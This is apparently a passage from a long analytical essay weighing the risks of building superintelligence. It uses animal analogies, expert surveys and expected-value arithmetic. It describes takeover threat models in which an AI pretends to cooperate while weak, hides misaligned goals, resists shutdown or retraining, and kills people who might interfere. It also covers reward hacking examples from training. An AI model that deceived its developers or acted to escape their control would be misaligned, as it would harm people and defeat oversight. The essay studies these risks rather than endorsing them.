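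*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, treats deterrence as promising but warns that it could lead to military escalation, and doubts that it could do more than slow AI down. If developers learned to protect their projects against cyberattack and other sabotage, missile strikes would be the only threat left. States would also need to know when a rival was close to superintelligence, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder to observe than the proposal assumes. A state might strike a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that building superintelligence gives states a reason for conflict with or without MAIM. That is probably right, but it is a stronger reason to avoid the race than to manage it through deterrence.

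The comparison with nuclear weapons is also weak because, according to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), waiting is much safer in a nuclear standoff than in an AGI race. The paper models a nuclear first strike as a gamble in which a state with only a 10% chance of destroying its rival's arsenal should strike only if the prize is worth at least nine times the damage from retaliation. In its model of an AGI race, waiting doesn't protect the leader's rivals, because the leader will dominate them if it controls its AGI and they will all be ruined if it loses control.

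This result depends on the assumption that winning the race brings complete dominance. Fearon himself doubts this, and Rendall and colleagues cite his more recent argument that nuclear powers could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. They also give reasons to doubt that a state would attack first: leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the rival's programme, and the two leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. But a visible intelligence explosion could change leaders' minds. The race might also make war more likely in a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

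### War in proportion

Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) reports 65 conflicts involving states in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict Trends*, puts the year's battle deaths at about 153,000. That is about one in 400 of the roughly 62 million deaths from all causes in a year. Adding massacres of civilians and fighting between groups such as drug cartels brings the total to 244,600, or 0.4% of all deaths. These figures leave out people who die of hunger or disease because of a war. If there were four such deaths for every person killed directly, war would still cause only about 2% of deaths.

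Deaths in an average year are a poor guide to deaths in the worst possible year, however. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 0.1% chance each year of a nuclear war that kills a billion people. The expected toll would be a million deaths a year, more than six times the battle deaths of 2025, although the actual toll in nearly every year would be zero.

For people with 40 years left to live, removing that risk would extend their lives by only about five weeks on average. It would matter far more if medicine had already solved ageing, because the same risk would cut Bostrom's 1,400 years to around 1,220. Much of the value of lasting peace to people alive today therefore depends on the medical benefits arriving too.

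The prospect of ending war raises the break-even risk most if a war could permanently destroy humanity's future. If the chance of such a war is 0.1% a year, it is about 9.5% over a century. If a successful superintelligence would remove that chance, and a good outcome is worth twice as much as a peaceful future without superintelligence, the break-even risk rises from 50% to 55%. If a good outcome is worth only 1.1 times as much, the break-even risk rises from 9% to 18%.

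But the race could cancel this gain. If five years of racing carried a 1% chance of such a war each year, and not building superintelligence would prevent the race, the 18% would fall to about 13.5%. At 2% a year, it would fall back to 9%, the figure without any benefit from ending war.

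## What the comparison with mice shows

States at war can hurt each other, but humans might be unable to hurt a superintelligence. People often compare humans to mice to describe how unequal the two could be. The comparison can illustrate a gap in ability or how the strong treat the weak, but one does not follow from the other.

Chalmers uses the gap in ability between humans and mice to define superintelligence. He has a separate label, AI+, for an AI that is merely more intelligent than any human. The comparison is rough because nobody has a scale that measures both species, and Chalmers only assumes one for the sake of argument. It also sets a very high bar, since an AI could far outperform the best human minds, and be very dangerous, without being as far ahead of them as they are of mice.

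People seldom hate mice, but they grow crops, build houses, test drugs and protect seabirds, and whether mice live or die depends on what these activities require. A superintelligence indifferent to humans might treat them the same way. The size of the gap in intelligence is little help in predicting that treatment, since people may treat a mouse as a pest in one building and a pet in the next.

### How mice fare among people

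House mice have thrived by living near people, who unintentionally provide them with warm homes and stored grain. In *Tracking the Near Eastern origins and European dispersal*, Cucchi, Papayianni and colleagues (2020) examined 829 mouse specimens from 43 archaeological sites and found that house mice were already living alongside settled hunter-gatherers in the Levant about 14,500 years ago. The mice spread with farming, reached Cyprus as stowaways by about 10,800 years ago, and are now almost as widespread as humans.

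The house mouse on the Scottish islands of St Kilda depended on the human residents for food, and it died out within about two years after the last of them left in 1930. In the same way, humans might live on the spare electricity and goods of an economy that an AI ran for its own purposes. They could be comfortable, but only as long as the AI's activities happened to produce what they needed.

Mice show how harm can be a side effect. Tew and Macdonald tracked 33 mice with radio collars through a grain harvest, and Fischer and Lamey (2018), in *Field Deaths in Plant Agriculture*, report that 17 died. The combine harvester killed only one. Owls, weasels and other predators caught the other 16 after the harvest removed their cover. A superintelligence that wanted land or energy might likewise kill people without attacking them, if its projects ruined their harvests or cut off their water.

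It is hard to say how many animals die like this. A well-known estimate of 15 per hectare a year assumes that 25 animals live on each hectare and that 60% of them die, based on this study of mice and another of rats in Hawaiian sugar cane. Fischer and Lamey think the data are far too thin to generalise from. They also point out that farming in central Argentina increased the numbers of some rodents by giving them more food and fewer predators. Harvest mice, by contrast, seem to have become rarer in cornfields, although humans have never deliberately persecuted them, according to YPTE's *Threats to the Harvest Mouse*, a page by a British environmental charity for young people. The most likely cause is a change in farming methods, including combine harvesters and crop spraying.

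People do deliberately kill mice that get in their way. Spatz, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication*, counted 91 attempts to remove mice from islands up to 2019. Nearly all the successful attempts used poison. Excluding unfinished attempts and islands that mice later reinvaded, 51 succeeded and 19 failed. These campaigns are limited to places where mice do damage, and nobody is trying to exterminate the species worldwide. An AI might similarly be hostile only as a means to an end, killing people who sabotaged its power supply or tried to build a rival to it and leaving others alone.

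People breed mice for use in laboratories. According to the European Commission's *Summary report on statistical information on the use of animals* (2026), laboratories in the EU and Norway used about 3.56 million mice in 2023, or 44.6% of all the animals they used for the first time that year. The United States has no official total, because its Animal Welfare Act excludes rats and mice bred for research. In *Estimating mouse and rat use in American laboratories*, Carbone (2021) put the number of rats and mice used at about 111.5 million a year, most of them mice. Carbone found that rats and mice made up 99.3% of the mammals at 16 large institutions, then assumed that the 780,070 other mammals in the national statistics were the remaining 0.7%. The estimate is very sensitive to that share, and Carbone gives a range of 21 million to 195 million.

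The human equivalent would be an AI that bred people for experiments, which could be worse than extinction. But laboratories use mice largely because mouse bodies resemble human ones, and an AI has no such body to heal. It would need some other reason, such as curiosity about how evolved minds work. It might also have better methods than experimenting on people. The number of mice used in European laboratories fell by 19.3% between 2018 and 2023, and the European Commission reports large falls in animal use in several areas of testing where laboratories had adopted alternatives.

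Pet mice get food, warmth and protection from cats, but their owners decide where they live and whether they breed. If an AI kept humans this way, they might be content and still have no say in their future, much as in Bostrom's false utopia.

Finally, people work to protect rare mice. *Lessons Learned for Pre-Emptive Capture Management as a Tool for Wildlife Conservation* describes how conservationists poisoned the rats on California's Anacapa Islands in 2001 and 2002 without losing the native deer mouse. They caught 185 deer mice before the first poisoning and released 174 of them five months later. This kind of protection aims to preserve the species, and a small population is enough for that. Gould's mouse, which scientists had believed extinct for more than 150 years, survives on a few small islands off Western Australia, as the Australian National University's *Shock find brings extinct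 mouse back from the dead* (2021) explains. An AI that valued humans for their rarity might keep a few thousand of them on a reserve.

Several of these outcomes would leave humanity alive, but most would still be existential catastrophes, because humans would have permanently lost control of their future. They also change the break-even risk, and a small chance of something much worse than death can change it more than a large chance of survival. Suppose again that life without superintelligence is worth 1 and a good outcome 10, so that the break-even risk is 90% if every failure means extinction. If half of all failures instead left people living like house mice, in a world worth 0.5, the average failure would be worth 0.25 and the break-even risk would rise only to about 92%. But if one failure in ten left people living like laboratory mice, in a world worth −50, and the rest killed everyone,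 the average failure would be worth −5 and the break-even risk would fall to 60%.

### How humans differ from mice

Humans design and train AI, whereas mice had no part in making humans. In Milan Cvitkovic's satire *Concrete Problems in Human Safety*, two mouse scientists, Little and King, overlook how little influence mice have. They report that humans have greatly benefited mouse society, providing four times as much easily accessible food and twice as many warm nesting sites, but have also caused a worrying number of deaths. They propose research on keeping human food-gathering "motivated by a desire to provide surplus food to mice" and on keeping mice in control of human activity.

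The joke is that people never gathered food for the sake of mice, and that mice control nothing. The mice have mistaken a side effect for a purpose. People could make the same mistake about an AI that helped them only because doing so currently served some other goal. But unlike Little and King, AI developers can choose what an AI learns from, test it, and retrain it or decide not to release it. This is the most reassuring difference between humans and mice, provided that training produces the goals developers intend and that they find out in time if it doesn't.

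AI's training on human writing is only partly reassuring. An AI that has read millions of books will understand what people value far better than any human understands a mouse, so it is unlikely to harm people out of ignorance. But understanding people does not guarantee that it will care about them. Many of the scientists who know most about mice experiment on them, and human writing describes cruelty and conquest as well as kindness.

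People can also bargain. The AI researcher Katja Grace argued in 2023 that humans do not trade with ants mainly because they cannot talk to them. Otherwise, ants could, for example, inspect places too small for a person in exchange for food. Humans and a superintelligence would be able to talk, so they might find trades that benefit both.

Trade protects people only while what they offer is worth more to the AI than the resources they use. Suppose a person's work is worth $20 a day to an AI, while the land and energy that keep the person alive would earn it $30 a day if used differently. An AI that respected human property could still trade, but one that did not would gain $10 a day by taking the land and energy. People also could not be sure that the AI would keep its promises once it had grown stronger, which is the problem Fearon described.

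Mice are very hard to get rid of, an advantage that humans would lack. The 73% success rate on islands was the lowest for any group of animals that Spatz and colleagues compared, and islands are much easier to clear than continents. Field mice can have three or four litters a year, each with four to six young, so a few survivors can soon replace a population. Humans are larger and easier to find, and they take well over a decade to grow up. They are also much better than mice at organising resistance, but a superintelligence would be better than humans at overcoming it.

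Even for mice, this protection may not last. *Population dynamics and resource availability drive seasonal shifts* notes that successful eradications have become common in recent years. *The LAST Mile* assesses genetic methods that could help where poison is unsuitable, for example because it would kill other species or the public would reject it. If a species survives because a stronger one can't remove it, it becomes less safe as the stronger one's methods improve.

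House mice also thrive around humans because the two species have similar needs. Both are mammals that need warmth and fresh air and can live on grain, so a house built for people happens to suit mice. A machine needs no food or oxygen, and an environment designed for machines might be too hot, too dry or too poisonous for people. Humans would therefore be less likely to thrive by accident among machines than house mice are among people.

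### Ants with faithful servants

Giving a superintelligence the goals people want might not be enough. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines that ants have somehow aligned humans with their interests, meaning that the humans do what the ants would want, as the ants themselves understand it. He describes the results in seven short memoirs by humans who serve ants.

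In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for their colony and spear anteaters. When the ants start dying of a disease, the humans don't know what to do, because they have only worked on tasks that an ant could understand. Colonies collapse while the humans carry on working. In other memoirs, humans who are free to study discover that a fungus causes the disease, but restrictions on their actions stop them from curing it. One group may only give the ants information, and it cannot explain infection to an ant. Another may act only in ways that ants would recognise, so it leads infected ants away from the colony but may not develop an antifungal drug.

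Humans with more freedom cause other problems. In one memoir, humans find killing anteaters so satisfying that they farm the animals, release them beside the colonies and spear them, sometimes after they have eaten some ants. In another, humans fill the galaxy with laboratories devoted to the ants' safety, but treat the ant hill as sacred and never let the ants leave Earth. In the last, a council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand, and decides to send some ants off at close to the speed of light so that they can watch other colonies develop faster.

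The memoirs suggest that making a superintelligence safer could also make it less useful. An AI limited to actions people understood might be unable to offer the treatments that made it worth building. If such limits reduced the value of a good outcome from 10 to 2, the break-even risk would fall from 90% to 50%.

Conitzer acknowledges that the stories depend on the ants being fundamentally unable to understand what is happening. If AI ends up only somewhat beyond what a talented person could grasp after a lifetime of study, humans could still usefully take part in decisions. He doubts AI would stop there, and mentions quantum physics, which people still struggle to understand intuitively a century after it was developed.

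But people can want a treatment without understanding it. Doctors used anaesthetics for more than a century before anyone could explain well how they worked, because it was obvious that patients felt no pain. Humans, unlike ants, can ask for a cure and run a trial to see whether it saves lives. The memoirs about the fungus therefore exaggerate the difficulty for medicine. The spaceship is a better guide to choices that nobody has considered, where people would have no settled wishes for an AI to follow and no obvious way to judge the result.

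### Gorillas and sparrows

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell compares humans to gorillas. The ancestors of today's gorillas also gave rise, by accident, to humans, and whether gorillas survive now depends on what humans do. Gorillas are therefore a closer comparison than mice for people who create something more intelligent than themselves. They also show that a smaller gap in ability is not necessarily safer. Gorillas are far more intelligent than mice, and people generally like them more, but both gorilla species are critically endangered. They breed slowly and need forests that people want for other things, while house mice can live in people's kitchens.

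Neither gorillas nor mice decided to create humans, but the sparrows in the fable that opens Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) can choose whether to raise an owl. They want one to help them build their nests and look after their old and young. One sparrow suggests learning how to tame owls first, but most of the flock flies off to look for an egg. The few that stay behind find that taming is hard to study without an owl to practise on, and Bostrom leaves the ending open. AI developers are better off in one respect, since they can practise on weaker systems, but a method that works on those might fail on a superintelligent one.

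### Possible and probable

An analogy can show that something is possible. People have made life harder for the harvest mouse without wishing it any harm, so a superintelligence could conceivably harm humans without hating them. The house mouse has survived alongside people, which suggests that even an indifferent superintelligence would not be certain to wipe humans out.

If one estimates the risk from superintelligence by counting how other species have fared alongside humans, the answer depends on which species one counts. People ignore most of the species they live alongside, and most of those species have survived so far, which might suggest that a superintelligence would probably ignore humans and let them survive too. Mice and jellyfish fit this pattern and suggest a low risk, but gorillas and the many large animals that disappeared as humans spread across the world suggest a high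 one.

Adding more species would not solve the problem, because the stronger party in every case is human. The cases are evidence about what humans want and what they can do. A superintelligence might want very different things and have far greater power to get them, so estimating the chance that it would harm people requires evidence about AI.

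## How differing goals could turn into harm

How a superintelligence treated people would depend on its goals. The usual argument that this could go badly has four steps. Great ability does not give an AI any particular goals. Training may give it goals that its developers never intended. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, more time in operation and less interference. Finally, people hold resources and can interfere, so an AI with the wrong goals may take those resources or act to stop people from interfering.

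The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, endorses the whole argument. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) concludes that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods. Most critics accept that each step could hold for some AI but dispute how likely it is to hold for the AIs that people will build.

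### The steps and who disputes them

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that ability and goals are independent. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016) illustrates this with a superintelligence whose only objective is to minimise spam email. It might decide that the safest way to do so was to take over the planet and kill everyone who could try to get past its filter. It could fully understand the moral objections and still have no reason to act on them, because they rest on what people care about, and it cares only about minimising spam. The centre, a research group that works on preventing future suffering, points out that some highly capable psychopaths already understand morality without being moved by it.

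*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls such scenarios highly unrealistic. It argues that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive, so its intelligence comes with values built in. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which draws its tests from the decisions of machines in science fiction, also reports data that seem to count against the thesis. As AI becomes more general, it appears to gain common sense, which would make a paperclip catastrophe unlikely. Both papers may be right that some combinations of ability and goals will rarely occur in practice. But values that serve an organism's own survival can still lead it to harm its competitors, and an AI with common sense may still not care about people.

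Developers give a modern AI its goals indirectly, by rewarding behaviour they like during training and hoping that the AI learns the goal behind it. Sometimes they reward the wrong thing. Researchers rewarded one agent for reducing the number of unwatered tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Even when the reward is right, the AI sometimes learns a different goal. An agent that learned to open chests with keys also learned to seek out the keys, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Russell imagines a superintelligence making a similar mistake when asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It gives everyone tumours because that is the fastest way to test its drugs.

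David Thorstad discusses these cases in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* and doubts that such mistakes would grow into a threat to humanity. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. To be dangerous, an AI would have to give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that it outweighed the disempowerment. Suppose an AI counts the disempowerment of humanity as a loss of 1,000 and each star it controls as a gain of 1. It would leave people in charge if disempowering them gained it only 500 stars, but not if it gained a million.

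Thorstad thinks that AIs trained on a wide range of material are less likely to go so badly wrong. When he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, it said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model understood what people want, but weaker evidence of its goals, because an AI with dangerous goals would have strong reason to give the same answer.

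Instrumental convergence is the claim that most goals call for the same means. One of these is survival, since, as Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Money, computing power and information also help with most goals. So does preventing others from changing those goals, because an AI with the goal of making paperclips would make fewer of them if its goal changed.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) models this idea mathematically. Tarsney assumes that we know nothing about an agent's goals, so every ranking of the possible outcomes is equally likely. Suppose one action would let the agent choose later between outcomes A and B, while another would lead to outcome C. The agent will keep its options open unless C is its favourite, so the probability of this is two in three. If the first action left 99 outcomes open instead of two, the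 probability would be 99%.

We can't use this reasoning to predict an agent's choice if one action leaves outcomes A and B open and the other leaves C and D, because neither gives the agent more power. Tarsney proves that some choices will always be like this. But an agent with near-absolute power could bring about almost any outcome, including the one it most prefers, so this reasoning is most reliable when the agent has a good chance of gaining that much power.

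Thorstad objects that agents will not do just anything to get what is useful to them. He has plenty of uses for money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which argues that people's ability to overrule an AI is a disadvantage to it whatever its goals, concedes that this shows only an incentive and does not predict what the AI will do. Developers also try to give an AI scruples like Thorstad's, instead of picking its goals at random as in Tarsney's model, so a great deal depends on how well their training works.

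The last step is that people could interfere with a superintelligence. Even if nobody planned to switch it off, its makers or a government might try to later. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects an AI to seek dominance for this reason, and thinks it might pretend to cooperate while it was too weak to win. Amodei (*The Adolescence of Technology*, 2026) compares powerful AI to a country of 50 million geniuses, and thinks it would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. It would have no body, but it could control robots and get people to act for it.

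Sceptics doubt that an AI would go quickly from helpless to unstoppable. If its abilities grew gradually, it would need people's cooperation for years, and developers would have time to find and correct bad goals. But developers might still miss those goals if the AI was hiding them.

### Amodei and Häggström on first principles

Amodei thinks AI could take over, but he rejects the claim that it inevitably will. Some pessimists argue that training rewards an AI for completing many different tasks, that gaining power helps with most of them, and that the AI will therefore learn to seek power everywhere. Amodei thinks they mistake a vague argument about incentives for proof. He has worked on AI for more than a decade and believes that people who do not build it every day badly underestimate how often neat stories about it turn out to be wrong. The pessimists assume that an AI single-mindedly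 pursues one narrow goal, but Anthropic's research suggests that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives and characters, or "personas", from human writing, and that later training mostly selects among them.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls this a mixture of "it's complicated" and an appeal to authority. He writes that nobody ever denied the complications, and that if Amodei's experience shows the predictions will fail in ways that are good for humanity, Amodei owes everyone the concrete reasoning. Häggström also considers it uncharitable to say that the pessimists think disaster is inevitable.

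He is right that unpredictability is not reassuring by itself. If nobody can foresee what training will produce, the result could be better or worse than the theory predicts. But the research on personas gives a concrete reason to doubt that AIs will be single-minded, though it doesn't show that their personas will be kind. Amodei himself accepts a more moderate version of the argument. He expects some of the many strange behaviours that AI models develop to be persistent and destructive, and thinks that in a very capable AI one of these could endanger humanity, whether or not it involved seeking power. He therefore regards misalignment as a real risk but does not think theory alone can show that it is even probable.

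### Side effects, self-protection and malice

An indifferent AI could kill people just by building things. Humanity uses about 19 terawatts of power, and about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight reach Earth. If machines started at humanity's current energy use and doubled it every year, they would be using more power than Earth receives from the sun within 14 years. If that energy came from nuclear fusion, nearly all of it would end up as extra heat, and the planet would become far too hot for people or crops. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, mentions boiling oceans as one way industrial growth might kill everyone. The AI might also take living things apart for energy and materials.

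The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that even an AI with modest goals might keep growing, because such goals can be impossible to finish. An AI with the goal of protecting the White House could always make success slightly more certain, and might use the computing power of a whole galaxy to raise its chance of success from 99.99% to 99.991%. People usually settle for a meal or a job that is good enough, and developers could try to build AIs that do the same. Yudkowsky doubts that developers would be satisfied with such AIs. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he writes that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another.

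An indifferent AI could also turn against people to stop them from switching it off, retraining it or building a rival. Greenblatt thinks the takeover itself could kill almost nobody or most people. A weaker AI would probably kill more, because survivors would be a greater threat to it, although it might also need human allies for a while. Failed takeover attempts by other AIs could add to the deaths.

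Few writers expect an AI to want human suffering or death as an end in itself. An AI could use energy to pursue almost any goal, but it would need people to suffer only if its goal were very specific. People are often cruel out of revenge, rivalry or fear, motives an AI would not necessarily have. Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, there would be about an 8% chance of mass deaths because they actively wanted to kill people or do something equivalent, and about a 4% chance of human extinction for that reason.

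Training could still give an AI a wish to harm people. Humans appear throughout an AI's training, so its goals might be about them in some distorted way. Amodei worries that AIs could learn from science fiction to rebel, or decide that humanity deserves to die for its treatment of animals. An AI might also take on the character of an evil mastermind, much as some people like the idea of being one more than anything they would achieve by it. A simple mistake could also reverse a goal. In 2019 a bug at OpenAI flipped the sign of the reward in an experiment, and a language model learned to write the sexually explicit text that its human raters had scored lowest.

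Human malice is a more familiar source of harm. Amodei points out that mass killing requires both motive and ability, and that people rarely have both. Someone with the skill to make a biological weapon usually has a good career and a lot to lose. The cult Aum Shinrikyo made the nerve gas sarin and killed 14 people with it in Tokyo in 1995, but it could not make contagious weapons. An AI that helped anyone who asked would remove this protection. Suppose one person in a million wants to kill as many people as possible, one in 100,000 has the skill, and the two are unrelated. Among 8.2 billion people, about 8,200 would have the motive, but the expected number with both would be only 0.08. If AI supplied the skill, all 8,200 would have both.

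### Would it spare humanity?

It would cost a superintelligence very little to spare humanity. Even if it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, it could leave a gap for the light that reaches Earth. Earth has a radius r of about 6,400 km and is about 150 million km from the Sun, a distance d. It blocks an area of πr² out of a sphere of area 4πd², so its share of the Sun's output is

r² ÷ 4d² = 6,400² ÷ (4 × 150,000,000²) ≈ 0.00000000045

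Earth receives less than half a billionth of the Sun's light. People could survive on much less, since their bodies run on about 100 watts each. For everyone alive, that comes to 820 gigawatts, or about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

Yudkowsky replies that being able to give something up easily is not a reason to do it. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion would be $77, but Arnault will not send someone $77 just because he can afford it. If a superintelligence did not care whether people lived, leaving a gap for Earth would bring it a small loss and no benefit.

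Paul Christiano argues that an AI would need to care only very slightly about humans to spare them. People care a little about creatures far weaker than themselves, and he thinks they would collectively spend much more than a millionth of their resources on protecting what those creatures want. An AI that gave humans even a billionth of its resources could leave them their sunlight. AIs learn from human writing, and developers reward them for being kind, so Christiano sees no good reason to be confident that they would care a million times less than people do. He has nevertheless put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at around 50%.

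Soares and Yudkowsky answer that even slight concern must come from somewhere, and that it may be for something other than human welfare. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine an AI that spends a billionth of the universe's resources on giving free people what they want. It might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for ever, or count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms. Its other preferences could also distort its concern. People who want to preserve nature might still remove its most painful parasites if they could, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans might similarly alter them.

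These examples show that slight concern could go wrong, but not how often it would. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, from If Anyone Builds It, calls it overwhelmingly more likely that AI would kill everyone, which the examples can't establish. Christiano's main evidence is also limited, because it comes from a single species that evolved under very different conditions. Neither side has enough evidence to be nearly certain.

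Slight concern for people might also be too weak to protect them. Greenblatt expects that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial growth by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Even that delay might matter to an impatient AI, and an AI racing against others might be unable to accept it. Sparing people during a takeover could require a much larger sacrifice. If killing most people raised the AI's chance of success from 90% to 95%, sparing them would mean giving up, on average, 5% of everything it hoped to gain. That share is around a hundred million times larger than the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth.

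Greenblatt estimates about an 85% chance that AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive and, if they did, about a 20% chance that it would not be enough. Together, these estimates imply roughly a 70% chance (0.85 × 0.8) that the motive exists and protects people from industrial growth. Including other dangers, he guesses that a takeover would kill about half of all people on average, with a 25% chance of extinction. He describes these as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic.

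On the existing-people view, it matters a great deal whether failure would kill half of all people or everyone. Suppose a good outcome is worth twice as much as life without superintelligence, and that survivors of a failure would live as well as they would have without superintelligence. The break-even risk is then 50% if failure kills everyone and about 67% if it kills half. On the impersonal view, the break-even risk might hardly differ between the two cases, because humanity would lose most of its future in both.

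People might also try to secure their safety through trade. According to the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, Freedonia has to work 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia needs only 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

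The law of comparative advantage shows only that trading can be better than not trading. It does not show that one country, Freedonia, would gain more from trading with another, Sylvania, than from seizing its land. A superintelligence would likewise have a choice between trading with people for Earth's sunlight and taking it. Yudkowsky compares people to horses, many of which were sent to glue factories after cars arrived because their work was no longer worth the cost of their hay.

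Greenblatt also considers trade with aliens. A superintelligence that spread through space might meet aliens who would reward it for having kept humans alive. Keeping them alive would take so few resources that even a small chance of a reward might justify it. The hope is slim because nobody knows whether such aliens exist or would care about humans in particular.

Other optimists expect people and AI to settle into a stable coexistence, as many species with conflicting interests do. Ethiopian wolves, for example, hunt rodents among gelada monkeys and generally leave the young monkeys alone. Greater ability would make it easier for an AI to destroy people, but also easier to avoid them by finding energy elsewhere. But to avoid people, the AI would have to keep doing without Earth's resources and keep watching in case they built a rival, whereas it would only have to destroy them once.

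Coexistence might be more stable with many AIs of similar strength, because any AI that attacked people would risk a response from the others. Amodei warns against relying on this. AI companies train their models in similar ways, and may base them on only a few underlying models, so the same flaw could affect all of them at once. The AIs might also remain at peace with one another without protecting people.

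### Outcomes worse than extinction

Some outcomes could be worse than extinction, which would at least involve no further suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks that if a superintelligence with badly wrong goals spread through space, the best outcome to hope for would be that its machines felt nothing. It might instead create vast numbers of conscious workers without caring whether they suffered. It might also simulate the evolution of life many times to learn how common aliens are, recreating millions of years of animal suffering each time. Both scenarios are possible only if computers can be conscious, and nobody knows whether they can. An AI could also make people suffer to blackmail someone who cared about them.

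Permanent tyranny would not require a misaligned AI. A dictator or a company could use an obedient superintelligence to take over the world, which Amodei treats as a separate danger. Better methods of making AI do what its owner wants would make such a takeover easier. Tyrannies have often ended with the ruler's death, but a cure for ageing could remove that limit. Life under such a ruler could be anything from comfortable to unbearable, so it would not always be worse than extinction.

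A calculation that sets the worst case at zero leaves all of this out, because it treats every failure as if it were extinction. Suppose life without superintelligence is worth 1, and building it has a 70% chance of an outcome worth 10, a 29% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of an outcome worth −W. The expected value of building is then

0.7 × 10 + 0.29 × 0 − 0.01 × W = 7 − 0.01W

If the worst case counts as zero, building is worth 7, far more than the 1 for not building. But if W is greater than 600, the 1% chance of the worst case brings the value of building below 1, so not building is better. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects most future suffering to come from a few rare scenarios of this kind, just as a few very large wars have caused most war deaths.

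On the existing-people view, if each person would live 40 more years without superintelligence, and a year of suffering is as bad as an ordinary year is good, a W of 600 corresponds to 24,000 years of suffering per person. If each year of suffering were a hundred times worse, 240 years would be enough. On the impersonal view, W also depends on how many minds suffer, and a superintelligence could create far more minds than there are people alive today. Some of these outcomes could happen even without superintelligence, because a tyrant might cause them with narrower AI, and that possibility should lower the value of life without superintelligence.

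## Where estimates of the danger come from

The 70%, 29% and 1% in that example are invented. Real estimates come from surveys, reasoning through the steps that would lead to a catastrophe, and experiments on present AI models. All three methods rely heavily on judgement because there are no past superintelligences to learn from.

### Surveys and panels

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey of AI researchers on such probabilities. Its 2,778 respondents, surveyed in October 2023, had recently published in at least one of six leading AI venues. The team asked them to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The median answer was 10% for "extremely good" effects, such as rapid growth in human flourishing,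 and 5% for "extremely bad" ones, such as human extinction. The mean for extremely bad effects was 9%, because a minority gave much larger numbers.

Many respondents took both extremes seriously. About 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Of the pessimists, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. Overall, 38% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or higher.

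These answers are now three years old. AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions a further round in 2024, with results still to come. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the survey leaned towards alarm. Grace and colleagues found similar response rates for most of the groups they compared, but within a group, worried researchers might still have been more willing to take part than unworried ones.

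Opinion may have changed since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, only 35% of Grace and colleagues' respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The questions were different, though, and neither asked for a probability.

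The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, as well as superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of predicting world events. In May and June 2026 it asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios. If progress is slow and AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, the probability is 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid and AI in 2030 matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks, the probabilities for the same years are 1%, 5% and 10%.

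In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 57.5% of experts on the same panel expected AI's overall impact on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive.

A median can make a panel look more certain than it is. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Different kinds of expert also give different answers. Hadshar describes a forecasting tournament that the institute held in 2022 with 169 participants. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

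### What individuals have said

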